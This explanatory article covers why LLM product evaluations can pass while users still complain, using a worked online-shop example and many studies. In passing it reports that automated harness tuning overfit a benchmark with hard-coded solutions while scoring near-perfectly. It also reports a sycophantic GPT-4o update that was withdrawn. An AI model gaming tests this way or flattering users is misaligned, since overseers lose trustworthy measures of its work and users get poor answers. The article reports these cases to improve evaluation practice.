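# Why a language model evaluation can pass while users complain

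## What does it mean when an eval passes?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a lot of text, that writes replies to text it receives. Companies use these models to build products such as support assistants, search tools and coding aids. Before releasing a new version, many teams run an eval (short for evaluation), in which they score the product's answers to a fixed set of questions. The eval passes when enough answers score well, and the team usually takes that as grounds for release.

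Sometimes an eval passes while users complain that answers are wrong, leave out what they needed, come too slowly or read badly. hamel.dev's guide *AI Evals* lists "tests pass while users still encounter problems" among common situations its readers face. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew within days of its release in April 2025, although its pre-release evals had generally looked good.

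At least part of the industry has little confidence in its testing. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, 26% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, and the survey covers what companies believe about their tests rather than how often the tests mislead them.

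### The product around the model

The model is one part of the product people use. In a typical assistant, developers write instructions that set the assistant's role, tone and limits, and these go to the model with every request. When a user asks a question, a search component adds passages from the company's documents that seem relevant. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model may also have tools, which are ordinary programs it can call, for instance to look up an order or start a refund. It writes an answer from all this material, and an interface, such as a chat window, displays the answer.

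GOV.UK Chat, an experimental assistant for British government information, works similarly. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how a user's question goes through information retrieval and then the language model to produce a response.

Teams usually don't alter the model itself. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined 20 case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners who work on deployed agents, systems in which a model works through a task in several steps, usually with tools. It found that 70% used off-the-shelf models with written instructions and no further training. Much of the difference in quality between companies' assistants therefore comes from the text, search and software around the model.

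You can learn little about a product from its model's published scores. The guide on hamel.dev separates model benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, from product evals, which test the model, instructions, retrieval, tools and application code together. The guide's example is an agent that cancels orders. Its developers need to know whether it picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer the order was gone. A high score on graduate-level science questions gives them almost no information about either.

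### The parts of an eval

A product eval has four parts: a set of test cases, a way of running the system on them, a grader, and a rule for what counts as passing. A test case is one input, such as a customer's question, plus any context or reference answer needed for scoring. Software sends each input to the system and records the output. A model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next, so Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes making several attempts at each case.

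The grader is whatever scores the answer. Code can check exact conditions cheaply and consistently, but it tends to reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Human grading is the most trusted, though it is slow and somewhat expensive. An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers by following written instructions. It can grade free-form text at scale, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises teams to calibrate it against human graders.

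A pass also depends on what the grader checks. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, a record of everything the system wrote and did during an attempt, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. If an assistant writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation, a grader that reads only the final message can still pass the answer.

An eval usually has two pass marks. The first applies to each case and turns its score into a pass or a fail. If a case has several graders, the team can require a pass from all of them or combine their scores into a weighted total. The second applies to the average across the whole eval, which is the share of cases that passed.

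Suppose an online shop tests its support assistant on 200 questions about delivery, returns and orders. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, the share of its claims that the supplied source text supports. If an answer makes ten claims and the shop's help pages support eight of them, it scores 0.8. Each question is one case, which passes if its answer scores 0.7 or above, and the eval passes when at least 90% of the cases do. In the latest run, 188 of the 200 cases (94%) passed, so the eval passed. Meanwhile, the live assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week and draws 300 complaints.

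### Testing before release and after it

The shop's eval is an offline evaluation, which means it runs on stored cases, without live users. Its main advantage is that a team can repeat it. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that uses a language model to reduce false alarms in a scanner for access keys left in program code. The team reran the same evaluation after every meaningful change to the instructions, the model or the surrounding software. It changed one major thing at a time and recorded the version of everything, so it could trace a change in score to its cause. On the stored cases, false alarms fell by 95%, while the share of real keys that the system caught stayed within a limit the team had set. The team considered this enough to begin an online experiment, but said explicitly that it did not prove how the system would behave in every production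 scenario.

The usual online experiment is an A/B test, in which a team randomly gives some live users the new version and others the old one, then compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain is good evidence that the change caused it. OpenAI runs these tests with a small number of users before a full release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. The method needs a lot of traffic, and Anthropic estimates that it takes days or weeks to give a clear result. It also tests only the changes that a team shows users.

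Production traffic is the requests that real users send to the live product. A team can monitor it without a comparison group by tracking errors, response times and ratings, and may also have people or LLM judges read a sample of conversations. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue that such monitoring is necessary because most tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot account for the dynamics of real use. The drawback is that users encounter each problem before the team does. The signals can also be hard to interpret. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that people can abandon an agent that passes every benchmark, and the team then sees usage fall without knowing what kind of failure caused it.

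Many teams rely more on people than on automated scores. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% depended primarily on human evaluation. In interviews for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), 17 practitioners described collecting user feedback, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and 13 described automated tests of the whole system. Practitioners often considered such tests nearly useless if based on traditional machine learning metrics.

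### What has to hold for 94% to mean good service

The shop's 94% means that, in one run, one judge gave the assistant's answers a score of at least 0.7 on 188 of 200 stored questions. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. People often read both into a figure like 94%. An estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which 200 questions the team picked. The standard error here is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200), or about 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%. That interval doesn't account for customers who ask other kinds of questions.

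The shop's managers want to draw the broader conclusion that the assistant serves customers well. This is a claim about user outcomes, meaning whether customers got what they needed and how much time and effort it took. Inferring it from the score requires five assumptions.

1. The cases resemble real use. The 200 questions have to be like the ones customers send, in subject, wording and difficulty. The assistant might handle tidy questions about the returns policy and fail on the half-finished messages about missing parcels that fill the live chat.
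2. The metric captures what users need. Faithfulness concerns only the claims that an answer makes. An answer that gives the return period correctly and omits the exception for sale items scores a full 1.0, and the customer discovers the exception when the shop refuses the parcel.
3. The pass mark separates good answers from bad ones. An answer with ten claims, three of them unsupported, scores 0.7 and passes, even if one of the three is the deadline for a refund.
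4. The average holds for every group of users. Suppose that 15 of the 200 questions concern overseas orders and that all 12 failures fall among them. The eval still passes at 94%, while the assistant fails four overseas questions in five.
5. The tested system is the one users get. Anthropic calls it essential that the system in the eval work roughly as the production system does. If the test supplies the current help pages and the live search still draws on last month's, the score belongs to an assistant that no customer has used.

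Any one of these can fail while the other four hold, and one failure is enough to undo the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites the measurement theorist Kane for the general rule that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and then adds a complication. Good evidence for each link separately does not guarantee that the links join. In Reynolds's notation, where Warr(C) means that the evidence for an inference C is sufficient for its intended use,

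Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Having enough evidence for each of two inferences does not mean having enough evidence to make one after the other. The shop could easily run into this problem. Suppose the team wants to generalize from the 200 questions to the questions customers send, and has shown that the two sets match closely. It also wants to use the judge's verdict in place of one from experienced support staff, and a separate study found that the two nearly always agree. If that study used only short answers in English, and many customers write in French and receive long answers, both findings can be correct and the team still has no evidence about the judge's verdicts on a large part of its traffic. Reynolds recommends writing down which system, users, conditions, outcome and period the evidence for each inference covers, and then checking that each inference ends where the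 next begins.

Even if all five assumptions held, the assistant would fail in 6% of its 10,000 weekly conversations, or about 600, supposing that each conversation contains a single question like those in the test. Three hundred complaints are consistent with that failure rate, and the team's 90% target would allow 1,000 failures. The number of complaints alone therefore cannot show that the eval is at fault. Stronger evidence would be a set of confirmed failures that the eval would have passed. The failures need to be confirmed because complaints can be mistaken. For example, a customer may insist that the assistant misstated the returns policy when it quoted the policy correctly and the customer had misread the date on the receipt.

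## Do the test cases resemble what users send?

The first assumption behind the shop's 94% is that its 200 stored questions resemble the messages customers send. Such questions often don't, usually because of how teams obtain them.

### Questions written before there are users

A team building a new assistant has no user conversations to draw on, so it has to invent its first test cases. Practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* struggled to imagine what users would ask, and some tested only "happy path" scenarios, in which a user makes a clear request and nothing goes wrong. Developers also know the product too well to think of some requests that users will make. The shop's staff are unlikely to ask the assistant to redirect a parcel that has already left the warehouse, because they know it can't do that.

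Teams often save effort by having a language model write test questions from the company's documents. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 questions generated this way from a university faculty's information system with 322 that students supplied in a survey. The students' questions were shorter, averaging 6.8 words rather than 15.7. They drew on fewer sources, 53 rather than 165, because most concerned a few administrative and procedural topics. Students also asked about topics that the generated questions didn't cover.

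One search component improved results on the long generated questions but not on the students' short ones, and it made the system up to eight times slower than the fastest configuration. A team that tested only on the generated questions would have had good reason to keep it. The students' questions came from a survey at one faculty, so they only approximate live traffic.

Generated questions also tend to be easier. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that retrieval-augmented systems consistently did worse on questions written by people. The top-ranked passage was often enough to answer the synthetic questions, but most of the human-written sets needed more. A likely explanation is that a generator starts from a passage that contains the answer and borrows its vocabulary, whereas a customer who has never seen the returns page might type "wrong size again".

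### Cleaned inputs

A team can make real messages easier to answer when it turns them into test cases, for example by correcting the spelling, removing an irrelevant complaint about the courier, or adding the order number the customer forgot.

The best measurements of how this affects scores come from programming. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks that test whether a model can resolve problems reported by developers in public software projects. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 of its problem statements with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. Of the real requests, 88% contained little or nothing beyond a description of the problem, compared with only 7% of the benchmark's statements.

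The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to include only the information that real requests usually contain, leaving the required fix unchanged. All seven models they tested solved fewer tasks, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. One model rose from fourth place to second, so a team relying on the original tasks could have chosen the wrong model and expected too much of it.

Casual wording alone had no significant effect. Missing information lowered success, and the omission that mattered most was what the software should have done. Leaving that out lowered success on bug fixes by 8 points on average in the four models that the researchers examined more closely. Adding typing errors and slang to a tidy test set would therefore do little to make it realistic. The experiment left out the strongest models of the time, and its agents couldn't ask the user for the missing details,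 so the size of the drop may differ in other products.

Some teams deliberately keep messy user inputs in their test cases. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has an internal eval called CursorBench. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one of its cases consists of a pasted error trace and the word "fix".

### GitHub's wrong-string problem

Cleaning can also remove what causes a failure, as GitHub found with its system for reducing false alarms about access keys left in program code. A scanner flags a string of characters that looks like a key, and a language model judges whether it is one. In real code, the flagged string is often near similar ones.

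GitHub illustrates the problem with three lines of code. The first contains a sample token for documentation, the second fetches a real key from elsewhere, and the third contains the flagged string under an uninformative name. The model may assess the sample token, whose name sounds more relevant to security, and give a plausible explanation about the wrong string. This failure can't occur in a test case with only one candidate string. GitHub's team noticed it because their stored cases kept some of the distracting code. Even with that code, a grader that checks only the verdict can miss the error, because the verdict will still be correct if both strings are harmless.

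The team reduced false alarms by 95% on stored cases. It had limited how many keys the system could miss, so it couldn't get this reduction simply by dismissing most alerts. It had also kept the test close to the production task. The result showed that the system could remove most false alarms from that dataset.

GitHub's evaluation did not establish that developers would see 95% fewer false alarms. That depends on whether the dataset has the same mix of easy and ambiguous alerts as live code, and on whether its labels are correct. Developers sometimes dismiss an alert because they have already replaced the key or because the alert is blocking their work, so a dataset that counts every dismissed alert as false will contain errors. GitHub therefore recommends manual review of important or ambiguous groups. Its article gives no figure for the reduction in live use.

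### Missing requests and wrong proportions

Several recent studies have compared published benchmarks with records of what people ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) collected about 6,000 climate questions that people asked chatbots, some from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. It compared these with about 3,000 questions from a benchmark that language models had generated from textbooks. A language model labeled each question by topic, by what the person wanted, and by the form of answer expected.

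Looking up a fact accounted for about 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 percentage points more than in real use. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covered. Even among questions about atmospheric science, the benchmark's main topic, the kinds of help requested differed between the benchmark and real use, so balancing the topics would not have been enough to fix the mismatch.

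Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used data on more than four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude. The 100 most common tasks made up just over half of all use, and the researchers sorted these by hand into six kinds of work. Reviewing, such as checking homework or commenting on the tone of an email, was relevant to 58.9% of this use by their weighted measure, but they found no widely adopted benchmark that tested it. They relied on their own judgment to sort the tasks, and one task could count toward several kinds of work.

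*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent inside JetBrains tools. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the SWE-bench family, but under half of the engineers' messages. The engineers also asked for explanations, plans and reviews. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common specific request in its logs was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for writing new code. Its sample includes only developers who chose to publish their sessions.

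These figures concern public benchmarks, whose makers weren't trying to match any one product's traffic. A company's private test set may be closer to what its own users send, or further away. Test cases can also differ from real requests without changing the score. When Slinko and colleagues split benchmark tasks into several messages, costs roughly doubled but success rates showed no stable change. More usefully for a product team, they found that three public collections of coding sessions had visibly different mixes of requests, both from JetBrains' and from one another, so a team has to measure its own traffic and can't rely on another product's.

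### Reweighting the shop's score

Suppose the shop's team sorts its 200 test questions and a sample of live conversations into the same three types.

| Type of request | Test cases | Passed | Pass rate | Share of traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy questions | 150 | 147 | 98% | 40% |
| Questions about a specific order | 40 | 34 | 85% | 35% |
| Conversations with several problems | 10 | 7 | 70% | 25% |

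The test set gives policy questions a weight of 75%, because they were the easiest to write. To estimate the pass rate on live traffic, the team multiplies each type's pass rate by its share of traffic and adds the results:

R = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of traffic that belongs to type i, and pᵢ is the pass rate for that type. For the shop, this gives

R = (0.40 × 0.98) + (0.35 × 0.85) + (0.25 × 0.70) = 0.8645.

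With the same assistant and the same answers, the reweighted rate is about 86%, below the 90% target. Over 10,000 weekly conversations, that implies about 1,350 failures instead of 600.

The ten conversations with several problems are too few to establish whether the eval meets its target. Together they carry a quarter of the weight, so each one moves the estimate by 2.5 points, while a policy question moves it by less than 0.3. Three of the ten failed. If two of those had passed, the estimate would have been 91% and the eval would have met its target.

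The traffic shares are estimates too, because someone has to decide which type each conversation belongs to, and that isn't always obvious. When Slinko and colleagues had three language models sort messages into 16 types, the models agreed on 76.1% of the labels. If the shop's true shares were 50% policy questions, 35% order questions and 15% conversations with several problems, the result would be 89%.

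The formula also assumes that the test cases within each type are realistic. If all 40 order questions include an order number and half of the customers leave it out, the 85% is probably too high, and changing its weight won't correct it.

Reweighting the results can't make up for a type of request that is missing from the test cases. Suppose 10% of traffic concerns faulty goods, which no test case covers, and the other three types share the remaining 90% in their old proportions. The team knows the weight for faulty-goods requests but not their pass rate, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 78%, if the assistant fails all of these customers, to 88%, if it helps them all. The team can narrow that range only by adding cases about faulty goods.

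Slinko and colleagues propose a score for how closely a test set matches its target traffic. For types of request, the score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. A score of 1 means identical proportions, and 0 means no overlap. The shop's test set would score 0.89, which is close to 1, even though the mismatch raised the shop's pass rate by more than seven points. A similarity score can help a team choose between test sets, but it can't show how misleading a result is, because it doesn't account for how well the product handles each type.

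### Cases taken from production, and how they age

Drawing cases from real conversations avoids many of these problems, but the way they are selected can introduce others. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built a test set from requests that its developers had typed to a coding assistant. Each case needed automatic tests to check the result, so Meta dropped requests to explain code or write documentation. For this set, it also kept only conversations with a single user message. The selection process reduced tens of thousands of candidate code changes to 132 cases.

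Every one of those cases also came from a conversation that led to an approved code change, so the set excludes requests from developers who gave up on the assistant and abandoned the work. CursorBench has a similar bias. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company finds cases by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it, and that its sessions come from Cursor's own engineers. Tracing cases this way is a sensible method for getting a correct answer for each one, but it leaves out many of the conversations that matter most to a team trying to explain complaints.

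Selecting test cases for difficulty also changes the mix. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) points out that WildBench, a benchmark drawn from real user queries, is filtered for hard problems and that over 70% of its cases contain only one user message. A random sample of conversations would avoid these distortions, but many of its cases would be harder to grade.

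Even a well-chosen set of test cases becomes outdated. If the shop collected its questions in spring, they don't cover Christmas delivery dates or the subscription service it launched in September. Cursor refreshes its cases every few months, and the amount of code in a typical task roughly doubled between the first version of CursorBench and the third. Meta keeps replacing cases partly because some of the tools needed to run old ones expire within 30 to 365 days.

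Refreshing the set makes scores harder to compare over time. If the shop's assistant scored 94% on the old questions and now scores 91% on the new ones, it may have become worse or the new questions may be harder. Running the previous version of the assistant on the new questions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Wear from repeated tuning

A test set can also lose its value through use. The shop's developers read the failed cases, change the assistant's instructions and run the eval again. Some changes help customers in general, but others only improve the answers to the stored questions.

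The score can rise by chance even if nobody reads the cases. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of the instructions, all of which would pass 90% of questions in the long run. On 200 questions, chance moves a score up or down by about 2 points. If the 20 scores varied independently, the best would average about 94%, and the team would report a 4-point improvement that didn't exist. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The effect is smaller in practice because different versions tend to fail on many of the same questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes freezing a shortlist of versions after tuning and using a separate pool of cases to report their performance.

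Small test sets are especially likely to miss differences that show up on other cases. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of instructions for checking whether evidence supports a claim both scored 16 out of 24 on the development cases, but their scores differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 cases kept aside.

Automated tuning can make test cases less informative sooner, because software can try far more versions than a person would. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that repeatedly revise the software around a model in response to test results. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the revisions had limited benefit on tasks that weren't used to make them.

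Keeping cases aside doesn't always expose the problem. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined automated tuning on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and attributed 89% of the average gain to overfitting, meaning improvements specific to the benchmark. Some of the revised programs contained fixed solutions, and in extreme cases they no longer called the language model. They still scored almost perfectly on the tasks kept aside, including types not used in tuning, because the same rules generated all the tasks. The shop could have the same problem if it generates its tuning and reserve questions from the same help pages.

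A reused test set can still be useful. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that studies of benchmark reuse have often found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. A team can check its own set by scoring the assistant on two more groups of cases, one reserved from the original set and one drawn from recent traffic. A lower score on the reserved cases than on the rest of the set suggests overfitting from tuning. If the assistant does well on the reserved cases but badly on recent traffic, the original set was probably unrepresentative or has become outdated.

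### When a test should differ from traffic

One good reason to build a test set that doesn't match traffic is to get enough cases of each type. The shop could test 70 conversations with several problems instead of 10 and cut the policy questions to 90. Conversations with several problems would then make up 35% of the test set, compared with 25% of traffic. The team could correct the proportions with the formula above and would learn much more about the type that fails most often.

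A random sample of user conversations can miss rare, severe failures. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for failing to measure how large errors are and how prone a system is to catastrophic ones. Suppose that one in 500 of the shop's conversations concerns an overheated battery, and that a bad answer could lead to a fire. A random sample of 200 conversations has about a 67% chance of containing no such case. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a week, about 20 of them will concern an overheated battery.

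The shop therefore needs a stress set, made up of cases where failure would be serious or where the team expects the assistant to struggle. If production data contains too few of these cases, the team can write more. GitHub supplemented realistic data with synthetic cases of code with missing context, placeholders and several strings that resembled keys.

If the assistant fails 10 of the 100 battery cases, and those cases resemble the real ones, about two customers a week will get a bad answer. This would lower the overall pass rate by only 0.02 percentage points, so we can't expect the representative set to reveal it. The battery cases don't measure how often the assistant helps an ordinary customer. Pooling them with the original 200 cases would give a pass rate of 93%, well above the shop's target, and would hide both the dangerous answers and the poor service on multi-problem conversations.

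## What changes when a real person holds the conversation?

Even if the shop corrects its test set to match the subjects, wording and proportions of its traffic, each case is still one message followed by one answer. A real customer might open with "my order's wrong", mention two messages later that it was a gift, and then decide to exchange it instead of returning it. The eval stops after the first answer, so it doesn't cover these later messages or whether the customer successfully acts on the reply, for instance by choosing the right form and posting the parcel before a deadline.

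A customer usually gets what they need only if they give the assistant enough information, the assistant answers correctly, and they act correctly on the answer. The probabilities multiply:

P(success) = P(enough information) × P(correct answer | enough information) × P(correct action | correct answer)

If 80% of customers supply the necessary details, the assistant answers 94% of complete questions correctly, and 90% of customers who get a correct answer act on it correctly, then about 68% of conversations succeed (0.80 × 0.94 × 0.90). The shop's eval measures only the 94%, because its stored questions already contain the details. The 80% and 90% are invented, but a medical trial has measured such losses.

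### The Oxford trial

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The trial tested whether chatbots help people work out what might be wrong with them and where to seek care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

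The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

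Part of the loss occurred before the model answered. In conversations with participants, the three models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. The rest occurred afterwards. In at least 31% of conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. Checking each transcript for a relevant condition would have produced about twice as many passes as checking the participant's final answer for one.

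The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully reply. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In another, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

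Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to an emergency room. The message that got the right advice, printed in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), twice described the headache as sudden. A test set with one wording of each question can't show how the advice changes with the wording.

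### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' success rates. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it for that scenario succeeded.

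An exam question gives a model a list of options and the relevant facts, which were chosen by someone who already knows the answer. In the trial, participants had to decide which symptoms to mention and how to judge several suggestions, and MedQA doesn't test either of these decisions.

The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model. They gave it a scenario, told it to act as the patient, and had it consult the same chatbots in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

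The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only 2 to 3 points more often on average. The researchers found no relationship between simulated patients' and people's accuracy in naming conditions.

The trial's participants read about symptoms instead of having them, so they lacked a real patient's worry and first-hand knowledge. Its ten scenarios about common conditions also can't represent all of medicine, or questions about parcel deliveries. The size of the loss will differ in other products, but the shop's customers, like the participants, have to decide what to tell the assistant and what to do with its reply.

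### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

The trial's models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Better models might ask for missing symptoms and give clearer advice. But they might improve mainly when working alone, which would widen the gap. A trial co-author argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

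A larger trial could help settle the matter. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people, who used either the chatbot DeepSeek or conventional internet search. It finished in July 2025, but the university doesn't appear to have published the results.

People with medical training have benefited more clearly from language models. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with access to a language model correctly diagnosed 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The trial had only 68 students, but chance does not plausibly explain such a large difference. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognize a sensible suggestion, which the Oxford participants often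 could not do.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two trials with clinicians. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, from 2026, clinicians who worked with AI did better than those who used conventional resources, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. Clinicians seem to get more out of these systems than they did in 2024, but a team still can't assume that a person working with a model will match the model's score.

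Google has tried a chatbot with real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation, and none met the safety criteria for stopping it early. The physicians corrected or supplemented what the chatbot wrote in up to six conversations. The result is encouraging about safety under supervision, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped.

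Researchers have mainly tested the most recent models with simulated partners. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks that each model could complete alone. Scores fell by 20 to 47 points once a teammate, played by a language model, created a problem. No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford design with models this recent, so it isn't known whether the gap has narrowed for the general public.

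### One request spread over several messages

A trial with people can't easily separate the effect of missing information from everything else they do. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) isolates that effect by splitting complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one math problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

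The researchers prepared 600 such requests across six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using another language model as the user. On average, the models lost 39% of the score they had achieved on the complete requests. For example, GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on math problems and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

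When the researchers put all the pieces of a request into a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording the requests wasn't the main cause of the problem. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause it.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones:

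A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Splitting the requests lowered the models' performance on good runs by only 16% on average, but it more than doubled the variation between runs. Good and bad runs of the same request were about 50 points apart, so a developer who tries a conversation once and sees it succeed has learned little about how it will go for the next customer.

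The transcripts suggest how this happens. Models often gave a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then stuck to those assumptions when the user supplied the facts. The shop's assistant could make the same mistake if a customer asks, "Can I return this?" It might assume an ordinary purchase and give the usual 30-day limit. When the customer adds that the item was bought in a sale, the assistant might apologize but repeat the 30-day limit.

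Repeating information helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with complete requests and 59.1% with split ones. When each new message also repeated all the earlier facts, the score rose to 65.3%. A single summary at the end raised it to 76.6%, but developers of a live product can't know in advance which message will be the customer's last.

Some of the experiment's rules made success easier for the models. A conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was correct, and the simulated user eventually supplied every fact the model still needed. The researchers therefore think real conversations probably go worse. But many users give more than one fact per message, and the models had no instructions to ask for missing details. A product team can write such instructions, so its losses may be smaller.

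Newer models do better, but the problem remains. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and measured a drop of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests but didn't have the smallest drop, so a team can't tell from single-message scores which model's performance will drop least in conversation.

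Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies contribute to its failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear right answer, about half of the failed conversations (303 of 595) now succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 successful ones now failed. Some of those changes would have happened on any second attempt, but in a check with one smaller model, the edit helped more than trying again. A stored question that opens a conversation has no earlier replies, so testing with one can't reveal this kind of failure.

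Searching a company's documents doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that every retrieval method it tested did worse when the question arrived in pieces, and the method that did best on complete questions dropped the most. Further training may do more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models on their own answers to complete requests and concluded that this can largely close the gap. It tested only one simple case, in which the user withholds facts at first, supplies them later and never changes their mind.

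### When a language model plays the customer

Stored questions stay the same whatever the assistant says, and hiring people to talk to it is expensive, so many teams use simulated users. A language model receives a description of a customer and a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes for a larger size, and writes the customer's side of the conversation. τ-bench, a well-known benchmark of airline and retail customer service, uses this method. When the conversation ends, software checks whether the assistant has left the company's database in the right state.

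*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with the customer played first by 451 people and then by 31 different simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

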